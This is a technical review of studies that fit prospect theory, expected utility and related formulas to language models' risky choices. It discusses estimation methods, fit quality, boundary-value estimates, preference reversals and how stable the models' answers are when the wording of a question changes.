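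Failures of strong stochastic transitivity mean less, even when the options are lotteries, because some comparisons are easier than others. Suppose a model that maximises expected money compares a 50% chance of 101, a 50% chance of 100 and a sure 48. It might choose the chance of 101 over the chance of 100 in 99% of runs, because the two differ in only one number. Comparing either gamble with the sure 48 takes more calculation, so it might choose the chance of 100 over the sure 48 in 55% of runs, and the chance of 101 over the sure 48 in 56%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that last figure to be at least 99%. The model falls 43 percentage points short, although it has one utility function, no distortion and the same ranking throughout.

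## Fitting prospect theory and its rivals to language models' choices

Counting violations does not show what caused them, so researchers have fitted formulas to language models' choices, estimating a utility function, a distortion and an amount of noise for each model.

### From answers to parameters

The researcher offers a series of lotteries with varying amounts and probabilities, asks each question many times, and records how often the model takes each option. A formula turns any set of parameter values into a predicted share for every question. For a choice between a safer option K and a riskier option U, the usual formula is

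P(K) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(K) − V(U)])),

where V is the value that prospect theory gives an option. It depends on the exponent σ of the utility function x^σ, the extra weight λ on losses, and the curvature γ of the weighting function. The remaining parameter, β, is the precision of choice, and a model with β = 0 chooses at random.

Maximum likelihood selects the parameter values that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a model takes K in 6 of 10 runs. Values that predict a share of 60% make those answers 2.8 times as probable as values that predict 80%. A computer compares candidates on all the questions at once, searching for the values that maximise

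Σ [k ln P(K) + (n − k) ln(1 − P(K))],

where k is the number of runs, out of n, in which the model took K.

The search returns a best set of values even when the formula describes the choices badly, so the researcher also has to measure the fit. One measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and observed shares. Another is McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the formula's log-likelihood to that of a coin toss. It is 0 if the formula predicts no better than a coin toss, and 1 if it predicts every answer with certainty.

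Researchers applied this method to GPT-4-generation models and disagreed about how well prospect theory described them. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the disagreement to the prompts. John Horton and co-workers had reproduced human patterns mainly by giving a model a persona, such as someone who is bad at mathematics. Without a persona, the more capable models tended to calculate expected values.

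### Prospect theory fitted to seven models

Wang and colleagues used 35 questions that the economists Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen had designed for a study in Vietnam.

| Series | Safer option K | Riskier option U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 questions) | 30% chance of 40, otherwise 10 | 10% chance of a prize from 68 to 1,700, otherwise 5 |
| 2 (14 questions) | 90% chance of 40, otherwise 30 | 70% chance of a prize from 54 to 130, otherwise 5 |
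| 3 (7 questions) | Even chance of winning 1 to 25 or losing 4 or 8 | Even chance of winning 30 or losing 11 to 21 |

In series 1 and 2, U's top prize rises from question to question, and a chooser's switching point is the prize at which they switch from K to U. A straighter utility function makes U more attractive in both series. Overweighting small probabilities makes U more attractive mainly in series 1, where the top prize is unlikely, so the two switching points can be used to estimate σ and γ separately. Series 3 measures λ.

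Each model answered every question 256 times, giving 8,960 choices per model. The open models had to answer immediately with a single label. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason first, but Wang and colleagues told them not to calculate expected values, so that their answers would resemble people's quick, intuitive ones. Wang and colleagues treated a fit as reliable if its mean absolute error was at most 0.20 and its pseudo-R² was at least 0.10.

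| Chooser | σ | λ | γ | Mean error | Pseudo-R² | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Tanaka and co-workers) | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
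| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |

The formula clearly fails to fit the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. On average, it misses Llama's observed shares by 33 percentage points. With 256 independent runs per question, sampling error alone would produce an average miss of at most about 2.5 points. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's σ is narrow, from 0.578 to 0.592. Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals by simulating choices from the fitted formula, so they measure how precise an estimate would be if the formula were right.

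The thresholds are lenient. If a model took K in 68% of runs regardless of the amounts, a rule that always predicted 68% would have a pseudo-R² of 0.10. Most of the fits that pass are still off by 11 to 16 points, far more than sampling error explains. Qwen 2.5 7B is the exception, with an error of 4.7 points. Even perfect predictions would score only about 0.12 for a model whose choices split 70 to 30, so Qwen's low pseudo-R² does not indicate a bad fit.

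Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models fit prospect theory better, and they recommend using models with at least 14 billion parameters when relying on the theory. Their results give little support for that cutoff, since Qwen 2.5 14B failed and the 7B version had the smallest error of all. They also describe the models as slightly less risk-averse than people, but every model's σ is below the human value of 0.670, which implies a more curved utility function and more risk aversion for gains.

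The estimates of σ are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues fixed the precision β at 1. Large values of σ produce large differences in value and nearly certain choices, while small values produce nearly random choices, so σ has to account for noise as well as curvature. Suppose a model compares expected values, but so noisily that it takes K in 32% of runs when U offers a 10% chance of 300. If γ is 1, the formula can match that share only with σ at about 0.70, which would be read as risk aversion even though the model's choices are only noisy.

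GPT-5-Mini's fit passes comfortably, but its parameters imply strange choices. With γ at 2.888, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.001, a 50% chance 0.21 and a 90% chance 0.82. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-5-Mini takes K in 70% of runs when U's top prize is 68 and in 69% when it is 1,700, even though U's expected value is then 174.5 and K's is 19. With the human estimates, the predicted share falls from 84% to almost zero over the same range.

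This weighting function cannot produce the human common ratio effect. Cutting a probability by a fifth halves its weight when the cut is from 25% to 20%, but reduces it by 35% when the cut is from 100% to 80%. For some prizes, a chooser with these weights would therefore gamble when the safer prize is certain and play safe when both prizes are unlikely, which is the reverse of what people do.

GPT-5-Mini may not have a distortion at all. Undistorted expected utility with logarithmic utility also favours K throughout series 1. In series 2 it switches to U at a prize of about 94, while the fitted formula switches at 110, so the majority choices differ on at most two of the 28 questions. With β fixed at 1, the formula could not represent this explanation, because a power function approaches the logarithm's ranking of gambles only as σ approaches zero, where the formula predicts random choices.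 A free precision parameter would have allowed a fair comparison.

### When words replace numbers

People often describe a risk as "likely" or "doubtful" instead of giving a number. To test whether prospect theory's parameters stay stable when such phrases replace numbers, Wang and colleagues first estimated each phrase's numerical equivalent for each model. The model chose between, for example, a 45% chance of $100 and being "likely" to win $100. The equivalent was the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time.

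In their choices, Qwen 2.5 32B treated "likely" as equivalent to a 65% chance, GPT-5-Mini to 50% and Llama to 42%, while people in an earlier study put it at 80%. Some equivalents were much further from human usage. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated "somewhat likely" as equivalent to a 4.9% chance, while people put it at 70%. Gemini may have misunderstood the phrase, or it may have avoided vague odds even when the precise alternative was a much lower chance. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

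Wang and colleagues then put the phrases into the original lotteries and fitted the five open models again. When phrases replaced the numbers in both options, the fits for four of the five models changed from reliable to unreliable or the reverse.

| Model | γ, numbers | γ, words | Mean error, numbers | Mean error, words | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 | 1.478 | 0.332 | 0.155 | Only with words |
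| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 1.332 | 0.155 | 0.075 | Both |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.645 | 0.987 | 0.047 | 0.157 | Only with numbers |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.896 | 1.742 | 0.257 | 0.157 | Only with words |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.867 | 0.664 | 0.161 | 0.256 | Only with numbers |

For Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 14B, γ rose from below 1 to above 1, meaning that the models went from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them. Wang and colleagues take such shifts as evidence that the models' preferences depend on how a question expresses uncertainty.

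Part of the change has a simpler cause, which is that the phrases did not always match the numbers they replaced. For Qwen 2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10% and "almost certain" replaced 90%, but the model equated those phrases with 46% and 97.5%. These add up to 143.5%, so the lottery's description was inconsistent. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 32% and 68%, which is a different lottery from the original.

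The match was good for Qwen 2.5 14B, at 11% for 10% and 32% for 30%. Its γ still almost doubled, and its loss aversion rose from 1.9 to 2.5. This is the clearest sign of instability in the experiment, but the fit with numerical probabilities had failed, so there was no reliable measure of distortion to compare with the result for words.

### Reasoning and conversational models

When models may calculate, their choices divide into two groups. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 language models on three pairs of gambles, and 360 people on the same pairs:

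- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for sure
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The questions also varied the order of the two options and asked for one of three kinds of explanation. This made 324 versions, and each model received each version ten times.

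The answers of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 with one another and with those of a chooser that always takes the higher expected value. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, formed a second group, whose answers had correlations below 0.5 with that chooser's. Neither group closely resembled people. The highest correlation between a major commercial or DeepSeek model and the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku.

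Open models from the same family fell into different groups depending on whether their developers had trained them for mathematical reasoning. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B fell into the conversational group and its mathematical version into the reasoning group. Intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 models showed no systematic effect of the later training stages. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference arises earlier, when the model learns to imitate worked examples, but they did not test this separately.

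Asking for an explanation also changed the choices, especially in the conversational models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually moved the choices towards expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back, perhaps because a model without the right training writes more without calculating any better.

Ge and colleagues then fitted prospect theory with four parameters. They kept σ and γ but replaced λ and β with one precision for gains and another for losses, because in a choice between two losses λ multiplies the value of both options and so has the same effect as β. They fitted the model by minimising the squared error of the predicted shares rather than by maximising the likelihood. The fit columns give the correlation between predicted and observed shares. The values of σ and γ come from the questions with stated probabilities.

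| Chooser | σ | γ | Fit, stated probabilities | Fit, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
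| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The formula predicts the reasoning models' choices almost perfectly and the conversational models' much less well, particularly when gambles are described by past payoffs. Conversational models changed their answers with option order, framing and the kind of explanation. The formula has no term for order or explanation, so with stated probabilities it makes only six different predictions and cannot account for changes due to either. This poor fit is evidence that something other than the gambles affects the choice, but the model may still treat the gambles themselves in a structured way.

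The formula fits the reasoning models' choices almost perfectly, but the fitted parameters are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's estimates are σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, yet both fall outside their own 95% intervals (1.28 to 1.35 for σ and 1.14 to 1.22 for γ), probably because very different values fit equally well. The formula favours the gamble with the higher expected value in all three pairs whether it uses the estimates, values from the intervals, or σ = γ = 1. The data therefore don't show whether GPT-5.1 overweights small probabilities, underweights them or does neither.

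The human results show the same weakness. In the four-parameter version above, people have a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79. When Ge and colleagues went back to λ and a single β, σ fell to 0.04 and γ to 0.13, with λ at 66. Both versions had a mean squared error of 0.004, but the first describes mild curvature with almost random choices between losses, and the second describes an extreme distortion of both money and probability. Ge and colleagues warn that the parameters are a summary, not an established mechanism.

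A rival regret formula's predictions correlated less with the reasoning models' choices than prospect theory's did (0.61 against 1.00 for GPT-5.1). But when the probabilities were stated, the regret formula's precision parameter stopped at the lower limit of the search for every chooser, so this is weak evidence against regret theory in general.

### A comparison with expected value and expected utility

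Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested prospect theory against simpler accounts. They gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. In some questions the gamble mixed a gain with a loss, and in others all the outcomes were gains or all were losses. They ran each model 30 times, with a different set of 90 questions each time, and treated each run as a simulated participant.

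Marks and Vollberg compared expected value, a power utility function, and two versions of prospect theory, one with a single curvature for gains and losses and one with a separate curvature for each. All four had a free noise parameter. They were compared using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalizes every extra parameter. Prospect theory scored best for eight of the nine language models, and for six of those eight the best version was the one with two curvatures. No formula described Llama 4 Maverick well.

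The loss aversion parameter λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, against 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. If utility is otherwise linear, a chooser with λ at 1.59 needs a possible gain of £15.90 to accept an equal chance of losing £10, and one with λ at 2.25 needs £22.50. λ was between 1.07 and 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and between 1.005 and 1.04 for GPT-5-nano, the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely. These values differ reliably from 1, but the difference changes few decisions.

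Most models mainly followed expected value. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, accepted the gamble in at least 94% of questions where it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% where it had the lower. Prospect theory fit the choices better than expected value did, partly because most models preferred the sure amount when the two options had equal expected value. GPT-4o-mini followed expected value much less closely, accepting the gamble in 54% of questions where it had the lower expected value.

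This success for prospect theory is not evidence of a violation of expected utility. Every gamble was 50:50, so Marks and Vollberg used the stated probabilities without estimating weights. Their fitted model is a utility function for gains and losses, with a different slope or curvature on each side of zero. A chooser that maximises the expected value of this function satisfies the independence axiom for outcomes described as gains and losses. It would violate expected utility only if it chose differently when the same final amounts appeared as gains in one question and losses in another.

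The models also rated how happy or unhappy they would be with each gain or loss, on a scale from −50 to 50, as an independent check on the utility function. When they rated outcomes one at a time, the ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then flattened, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. Eight of the nine models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

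Utility functions built from these ratings did not reliably predict choices better than functions of money. The most favourable case was Kimi K2.5 with its earlier ratings still in the prompt, where the utility functions beat a formula fitted to all the simulated participants together but not formulas fitted to each participant. The ratings may be a poor measure of whatever guides the choices, but they show that a smooth, curved value function can appear when a question is asked one way and largely disappear when it is asked another way.

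### Estimating preferences and imperfect decisions together

A formula that allows for noise but no other kind of error may produce preference estimates that reflect mistakes. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate several kinds of imperfect decision-making along with the utility function. They studied games with a shared resource or a shared risk, not lotteries. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played up to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule.

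The utility of an outcome depends on the model's own earnings X, its partner's earnings Y and an environmental result E:

U = (θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE) / 10.

Here θₘ is the weight on money, θₐ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner, θₑ is the dislike of unequal earnings, and θᵥ is the weight on the environment. Five more parameters describe how the model turns utilities into actions: its precision, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random.

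Different combinations of preferences and planning ability can explain the same action. A model may contribute little to a common fund because it cares little about its partner, discounts later benefits or fails to look ahead. Abels and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which assigns a probability to every combination rather than selecting the best one, so their estimates of the preferences reflect this uncertainty. When the choices don't distinguish between combinations, the result depends on prior assumptions, which here favour full planning and accurate choice.

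Joint estimation predicted held-out choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning or restricted the imperfections, and a formula fitted to one game still helped somewhat to predict choices in the others. But preferences from one-shot questions did not carry over to the games. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally in the one-shot questions, while the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero in every game.

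Abels and colleagues also instructed the models to hold particular values, which gave them a target to compare with the estimates. Lottery studies lack such a target. Across 23 profiles with a defined target, the intended and estimated weights had correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. The estimate for an individual profile could still be far from its target. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.42 in a game about a resource that could run out. The models may follow the instructions differently in the two games, or the formula may estimate the weight incorrectly in one of them.

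Of the four studies, this one comes closest to fully separating values from mistakes, but its formula does not allow for distorted probabilities. In the game about preventing a shared loss, the formula uses the stated probability of the loss. If a model overweighted that probability, it would contribute more, and the extra contributions would have to be attributed to another parameter, perhaps a greater concern for the environment.

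### What good, poor and boundary-value fits show

A good fit shows that choices are regular enough to describe with a short formula. It is evidence of a distortion only if the questions could reveal a violation of expected utility, and in two of the lottery studies they hardly could. Ge and colleagues used different amounts in each of their three pairs, so any consistent set of answers fits some increasing utility function. Marks and Vollberg varied the amounts but never the gamble's probabilities. Their results show how closely models follow expected value, which is a stricter standard than expected utility.

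Wang and colleagues' questions can reveal a violation. Suppose a model accepts U in series 1 for a 10% chance of 93, but refuses it in series 2 for a 70% chance of 100. If we set the utility of 5 at zero, the first answer implies that 93 has more than three times the utility of 40, and the second implies that 100 has less than 1.43 times the utility of 40. Both cannot be true if more money is better. However, Wang and colleagues compared prospect theory only with coin tossing, so the fits that passed do not show that any model needs a distortion. The human estimates imply switching at about 135 in series 1 and 71 in series 2, which an undistorted utility function can also produce.

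A poor fit is evidence against the combination of the formula and the researcher's assumptions about noise and presentation. Llama failed with numbers and passed with words, but neither result shows whether it has stable preferences. A useful next step is to compare the formula's predictions with those of a table that records the model's average share for each question. If the table predicts new runs well and the formula does not, the choices are stable and the formula has the wrong shape. If the table also fails, the cause is something that varies between runs, such as the order of the options.

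A parameter estimate that stops at the edge of the search range does not reliably measure that parameter. GPT-5-Mini's λ of 4.000 seems to be such a case, because other estimates in the same study also stop at exactly 4.000. The high value need not mean extreme loss aversion, since with β fixed, raising λ is one of the few ways to make the formula predict more decisive choices between gambles with losses. When Qwen 2.5 7B read words in place of numbers in option U only, its σ fell to the lower limit of 0.010. At that value, the formula predicts that the model is about equally likely to choose either option on every question, and λ and γ have almost no effect. The interval for λ therefore ran from 0.010 to 4.000, the entire search range.

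A precision estimate at its upper limit is less worrying, because any sufficiently high value fits a chooser that never errs. But the other parameters are then uncertain too, because error-free answers show only which option is better, not by how much. Marks and Vollberg therefore did not interpret λ when a formula predicted at least 98% of choices correctly. Ordinary limits can also be too wide to catch a failure. When Ge and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B past payoffs instead of probabilities, they estimated its σ at 48, well inside their limit of 1,000. At that value, a prize of 100 would have seven times the utility of a prize of 96.

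## Whether the same preferences appear when the question changes

A structural explanation holds only if the same parameters fit a model's choices when the question changes, but replacing numerical probabilities with phrases such as "likely" changed the fitted weighting functions of several models. Researchers can also test whether the parameters stay the same when a model prices gambles instead of choosing between them, decides for someone else instead of itself, or sees the same numbers in a story about a pension fund instead of a bare list.

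### Which changes are fair tests

Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability from consistency. A model is stable if its answers stay the same after changes that don't alter the task, such as swapping the order of the options. It is consistent if its answers also stay the same after larger changes, such as higher stakes or a different beneficiary. Stability is nearly always desirable, but consistency may not be, since someone can reasonably take a risk with their own savings and refuse the same risk with a client's.

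In a structural explanation, the utilities may change with the context, but nothing should change when only the wording does. The distortion might also vary with the context if it is an attitude to risk of the kind Buchak defends, but then the explanation has to specify how.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a likely, modest prize over one with an unlikely, large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. Rank-dependent utility cannot produce this preference reversal, because under that theory people choose the gamble with the higher value, and that gamble also has the higher certainty equivalent.

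A preregistered experiment from 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same reversal. The findings are preliminary, since the experiment appeared as a forum post and its author calls the accompanying paper a work in progress. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a likely gamble and a long shot of similar expected value, and eight control pairs in which one gamble was clearly better. In separate calls, each model was asked to choose between the two gambles, to price the first and to price the second. Across the four models, three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, this made 25,920 calls.

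Let c be the share of runs in which the model chooses the likely gamble. Let v be the chance that a randomly drawn price for the likely gamble is higher than a randomly drawn price for the long shot, with ties counting as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term is the rate of the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the likely gamble but prices the long shot higher. The second is the rate of the opposite reversal, in which it chooses the long shot but prices the likely gamble higher. If a model chooses the likely gamble in 90% of runs and prices it higher in 40% of pairings, the total reversal rate is (90% × 60%) + (10% × 40%) = 54% + 4% = 58%.

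| Main prompt format | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Classic direction | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Opposite direction | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Every model became more consistent at the highest setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The rate was low on the control pairs, so the models could compare gambles when one was clearly better.

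Random answers alone produce some inconsistency. If c and v are both 50%, the inconsistency rate is 50%, even though the choices and prices agree on average. The lower bound excludes this effect. It is the gap between c and v, which is the least disagreement that any pairing of choices with prices can produce. More reasoning removed most of the randomness, reducing the part of the rate above the bound from 14.2 points to 3.6. It removed much less of the underlying disagreement, as the bound itself fell by only 7.1 points.

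Sampling error can inflate the bound, because with ten answers of each kind, c and v will differ by chance, by about 18 points on average in the worst case. The difference between the classic and opposite rates avoids this problem because it equals the average of c − v, in which chance differences cancel out. It fell from 29.4 points but was still 20.1, so the lean towards the classic direction is probably real.

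Even so, inconsistencies that lean in one direction do not always show contradictory preferences. Suppose a model always chooses the likely gamble, but its prices are noisy and are higher for that gamble in only 70% of pairings. The inconsistency rate and the lower bound are both 30%, all in the classic direction, even though the model usually ranks the gambles the same way in both tasks. A model that gives both gambles the same price and always chooses the likely one scores 50%, although it may simply be indifferent. A stricter measure would count only the pairs in which the model usually chooses one gamble but usually prices the other higher.

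The post suggests several possible causes of the reversals, if they are genuine. The model may focus on the prize when asked for a price and on the probability when asked to choose. It may use different procedures for the two tasks, each coherent on its own, or it may have learned the pattern from published examples. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gemini's visible answers did not get longer at the highest setting, so longer answers do not fully explain the improvement.

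Loss aversion could also produce the reversal if asking for a selling price makes the model treat the gamble as something it owns. Suppose an agent does not distort probabilities, values gains at x^0.88 and weights losses twice as heavily. It chooses an 80% chance of $10 over a 25% chance of $32. When it sells a gamble that would have won, it counts the prize minus the price as a loss, and when it sells one that would have lost, it counts the price as a gain. Its selling prices are $9.14 for the likely gamble and $12.38 for the long shot. This would be a structural explanation, subject to the earlier caveat about reference points.

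### Prices that do not add up

Preferences can also shift with the question format when no gamble is involved. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of what a person wants, such as low fares or a short trip, and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. In the second, they were given two items with listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

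Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $500 for one flight and $420 for another. If the flights cost $360 and $300, the person gains $140 from the first and $120 from the second. The second fare would have to fall by $20 to make the flights equally good, so the model should answer −20 to the question about the pair. If its average answer differs, no single set of dollar values explains both kinds of answer.

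Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and description of the person. For each group, they found the dollar values that best fit the average answers. They then simulated answers that were equally variable but consistent on average, to see how large the misfit would be by chance. Five models had a larger misfit than chance would explain in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B did in four. The typical misfit was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels.

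Qwen had the largest misfit of the six models for both flights and hotels, so its fewer failures do not show that it is more consistent. More variable answers could explain both results, because they would increase the misfit and make a real departure harder to distinguish from chance.

The hotel figures are hard to compare with the others. The hotel questions involved only three rooms, so the fit adjusted three values to match 23 answers, whereas for flights it adjusted 19 values to match 38 answers. The hotel prices also ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night. The test assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally, but a traveller on a budget may mind a rise from $550 to $1,000 much more than one from $100 to $550. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such budgets. A model that takes the budget into account could therefore fail the test even if its preferences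 were stable.

Most of the disagreement was between answers to the two kinds of question. A model's answer about a pair of offers differed reliably from the answer implied by its separate valuations of the two offers in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The two methods reliably favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons. A system that uses these values to rank offers would therefore usually choose the same offer with either method, but could misjudge how much better that offer is.

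Answers about pairs of offers were not always consistent with each other either. The change in price from a first offer to a third should equal the change from the first to the second plus the change from the second to the third. In a small additional test, Ford and colleagues divided single differences, such as a longer flight, into more and more steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen.

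The items carry no risk, so a distortion of probabilities cannot explain these inconsistencies, which are in the dollar values themselves. But these values are the model's estimates for a person described in a sentence or two, and its assumptions about the missing details may differ between questions. Ford and colleagues also collected no human answers, so the results do not show whether people would be more consistent.

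### A cautious bid for the St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet people offer only a few dollars to play. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained this with a concave utility function. With logarithmic utility, for example, the game is worth as much as a sure $4.

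In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to state the most they would pay as a single number. Twenty-six models gave a finite bid at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at a temperature of zero, with a median of $20. These bids look like ordinary human caution, and a concave utility function would fit them.

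The researchers then limited the game to twenty tosses. A player who gets twenty tails wins $1,048,576, and every other prize stays the same. This version has an expected value of $21. Huang and colleagues classified 26 of the 28 models as bidding exactly $21 at a temperature of 0.7, and 25 at a temperature of zero.

No concave utility function or form of rank-dependent utility produces this pattern. The shorter game never pays more than the original, and after twenty tails it pays at most half as much. Half the models bid $10 or less for the original at the higher temperature, so many of them bid more for the inferior game, which violates stochastic dominance. Doubts about whether anyone could pay the enormous prizes do not explain this, because they would lower the bid for the shorter game too.

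More plausibly, the models use different procedures, bidding the expected value when it is finite and a conventional small amount when it is infinite. When asked for the expected value first, 23 of the 28 models still made a finite bid for the original game.

Other versions of the game had similar results. When the prompt gave each model $10,000 and a hundred rounds to play, about half the models bid $100 a round, the most they could afford, though a hundred rounds would usually pay back less than $1,500 in total. Huang and colleagues also assigned the models three occupations with low, middle and high pay. Only four to six models, depending on the temperature, bid more as the pay rose.

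Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the question changed the answers less than one might expect. At a temperature of zero, Huang and colleagues classed 13 of 112 response patterns across the four changed versions as human-like without this cue and 27 with it. These counts are only a rough guide because they judged human-likeness against earlier research rather than people's answers to the same prompts, though the dominance violation does not depend on that standard.

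### Changes of wording in even-odds gambles

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the question most systematically, but only for gambles with even odds, so their results don't show how the models treat a 1% or a 99% chance. To test the effect of wording, they gave four models the gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, rewriting the prompt in 37 ways and adding 31 sentences to it. They also varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately. The table gives the largest shift in the certainty equivalent, in tokens. For rewriting and added sentences, it leaves out the most variable fifth of the results.

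| Change | Claude Opus 5 | Largest shift among GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 |
| One added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.860 | 0.004 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 |

Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four. The other three models almost always switch to the sure amount at 10 tokens, which is the gamble's expected value. Their certainty equivalent is about 9.5 because the sure amounts are whole numbers. This is the closest to risk-neutral that the scale can show for a model that takes the sure amount when it equals the expected value.

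Some of the changes gave the model a possible reason to answer differently. The added sentences included "It is a Tuesday", which is irrelevant, but also one that made the tokens convertible into computing credits, which could change their value. Some rewritten prompts told the model that its goal was to maximise its tokens, which comes close to telling it to follow expected value. Opus 5's shifts of about 0.9 tokens for wording may therefore include reasonable responses, whereas changing the order of the options gives the model no reason to change its answer.

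### Changes of stakes, beneficiary and setting

Models that ignore wording can still respond to the size of the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million while keeping its payoffs in proportion, so the largest gamble was an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure payment about 8% below the expected value instead of the gamble. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, this discount grew from about 5% to 15%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. The smaller Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout.

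Expected utility theory allows caution to grow with the stakes, since some utility functions imply it. But growing caution contradicts the power function x^σ that studies of language models usually fit. Under that function, multiplying every prize by a million also multiplies the certainty equivalent by a million, so its percentage discount from expected value stays the same. Adding a probability weighting function cannot explain the growing caution, because the probabilities have not changed.

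Another experiment varied who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble was 9.60 when it decided for itself and 7.76 when it decided for a person. Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. The prompt asked the model to estimate the person's preferences, and people are usually averse to risk, so this shift may reflect a sensible belief about people and isn't evidence of unstable preferences.

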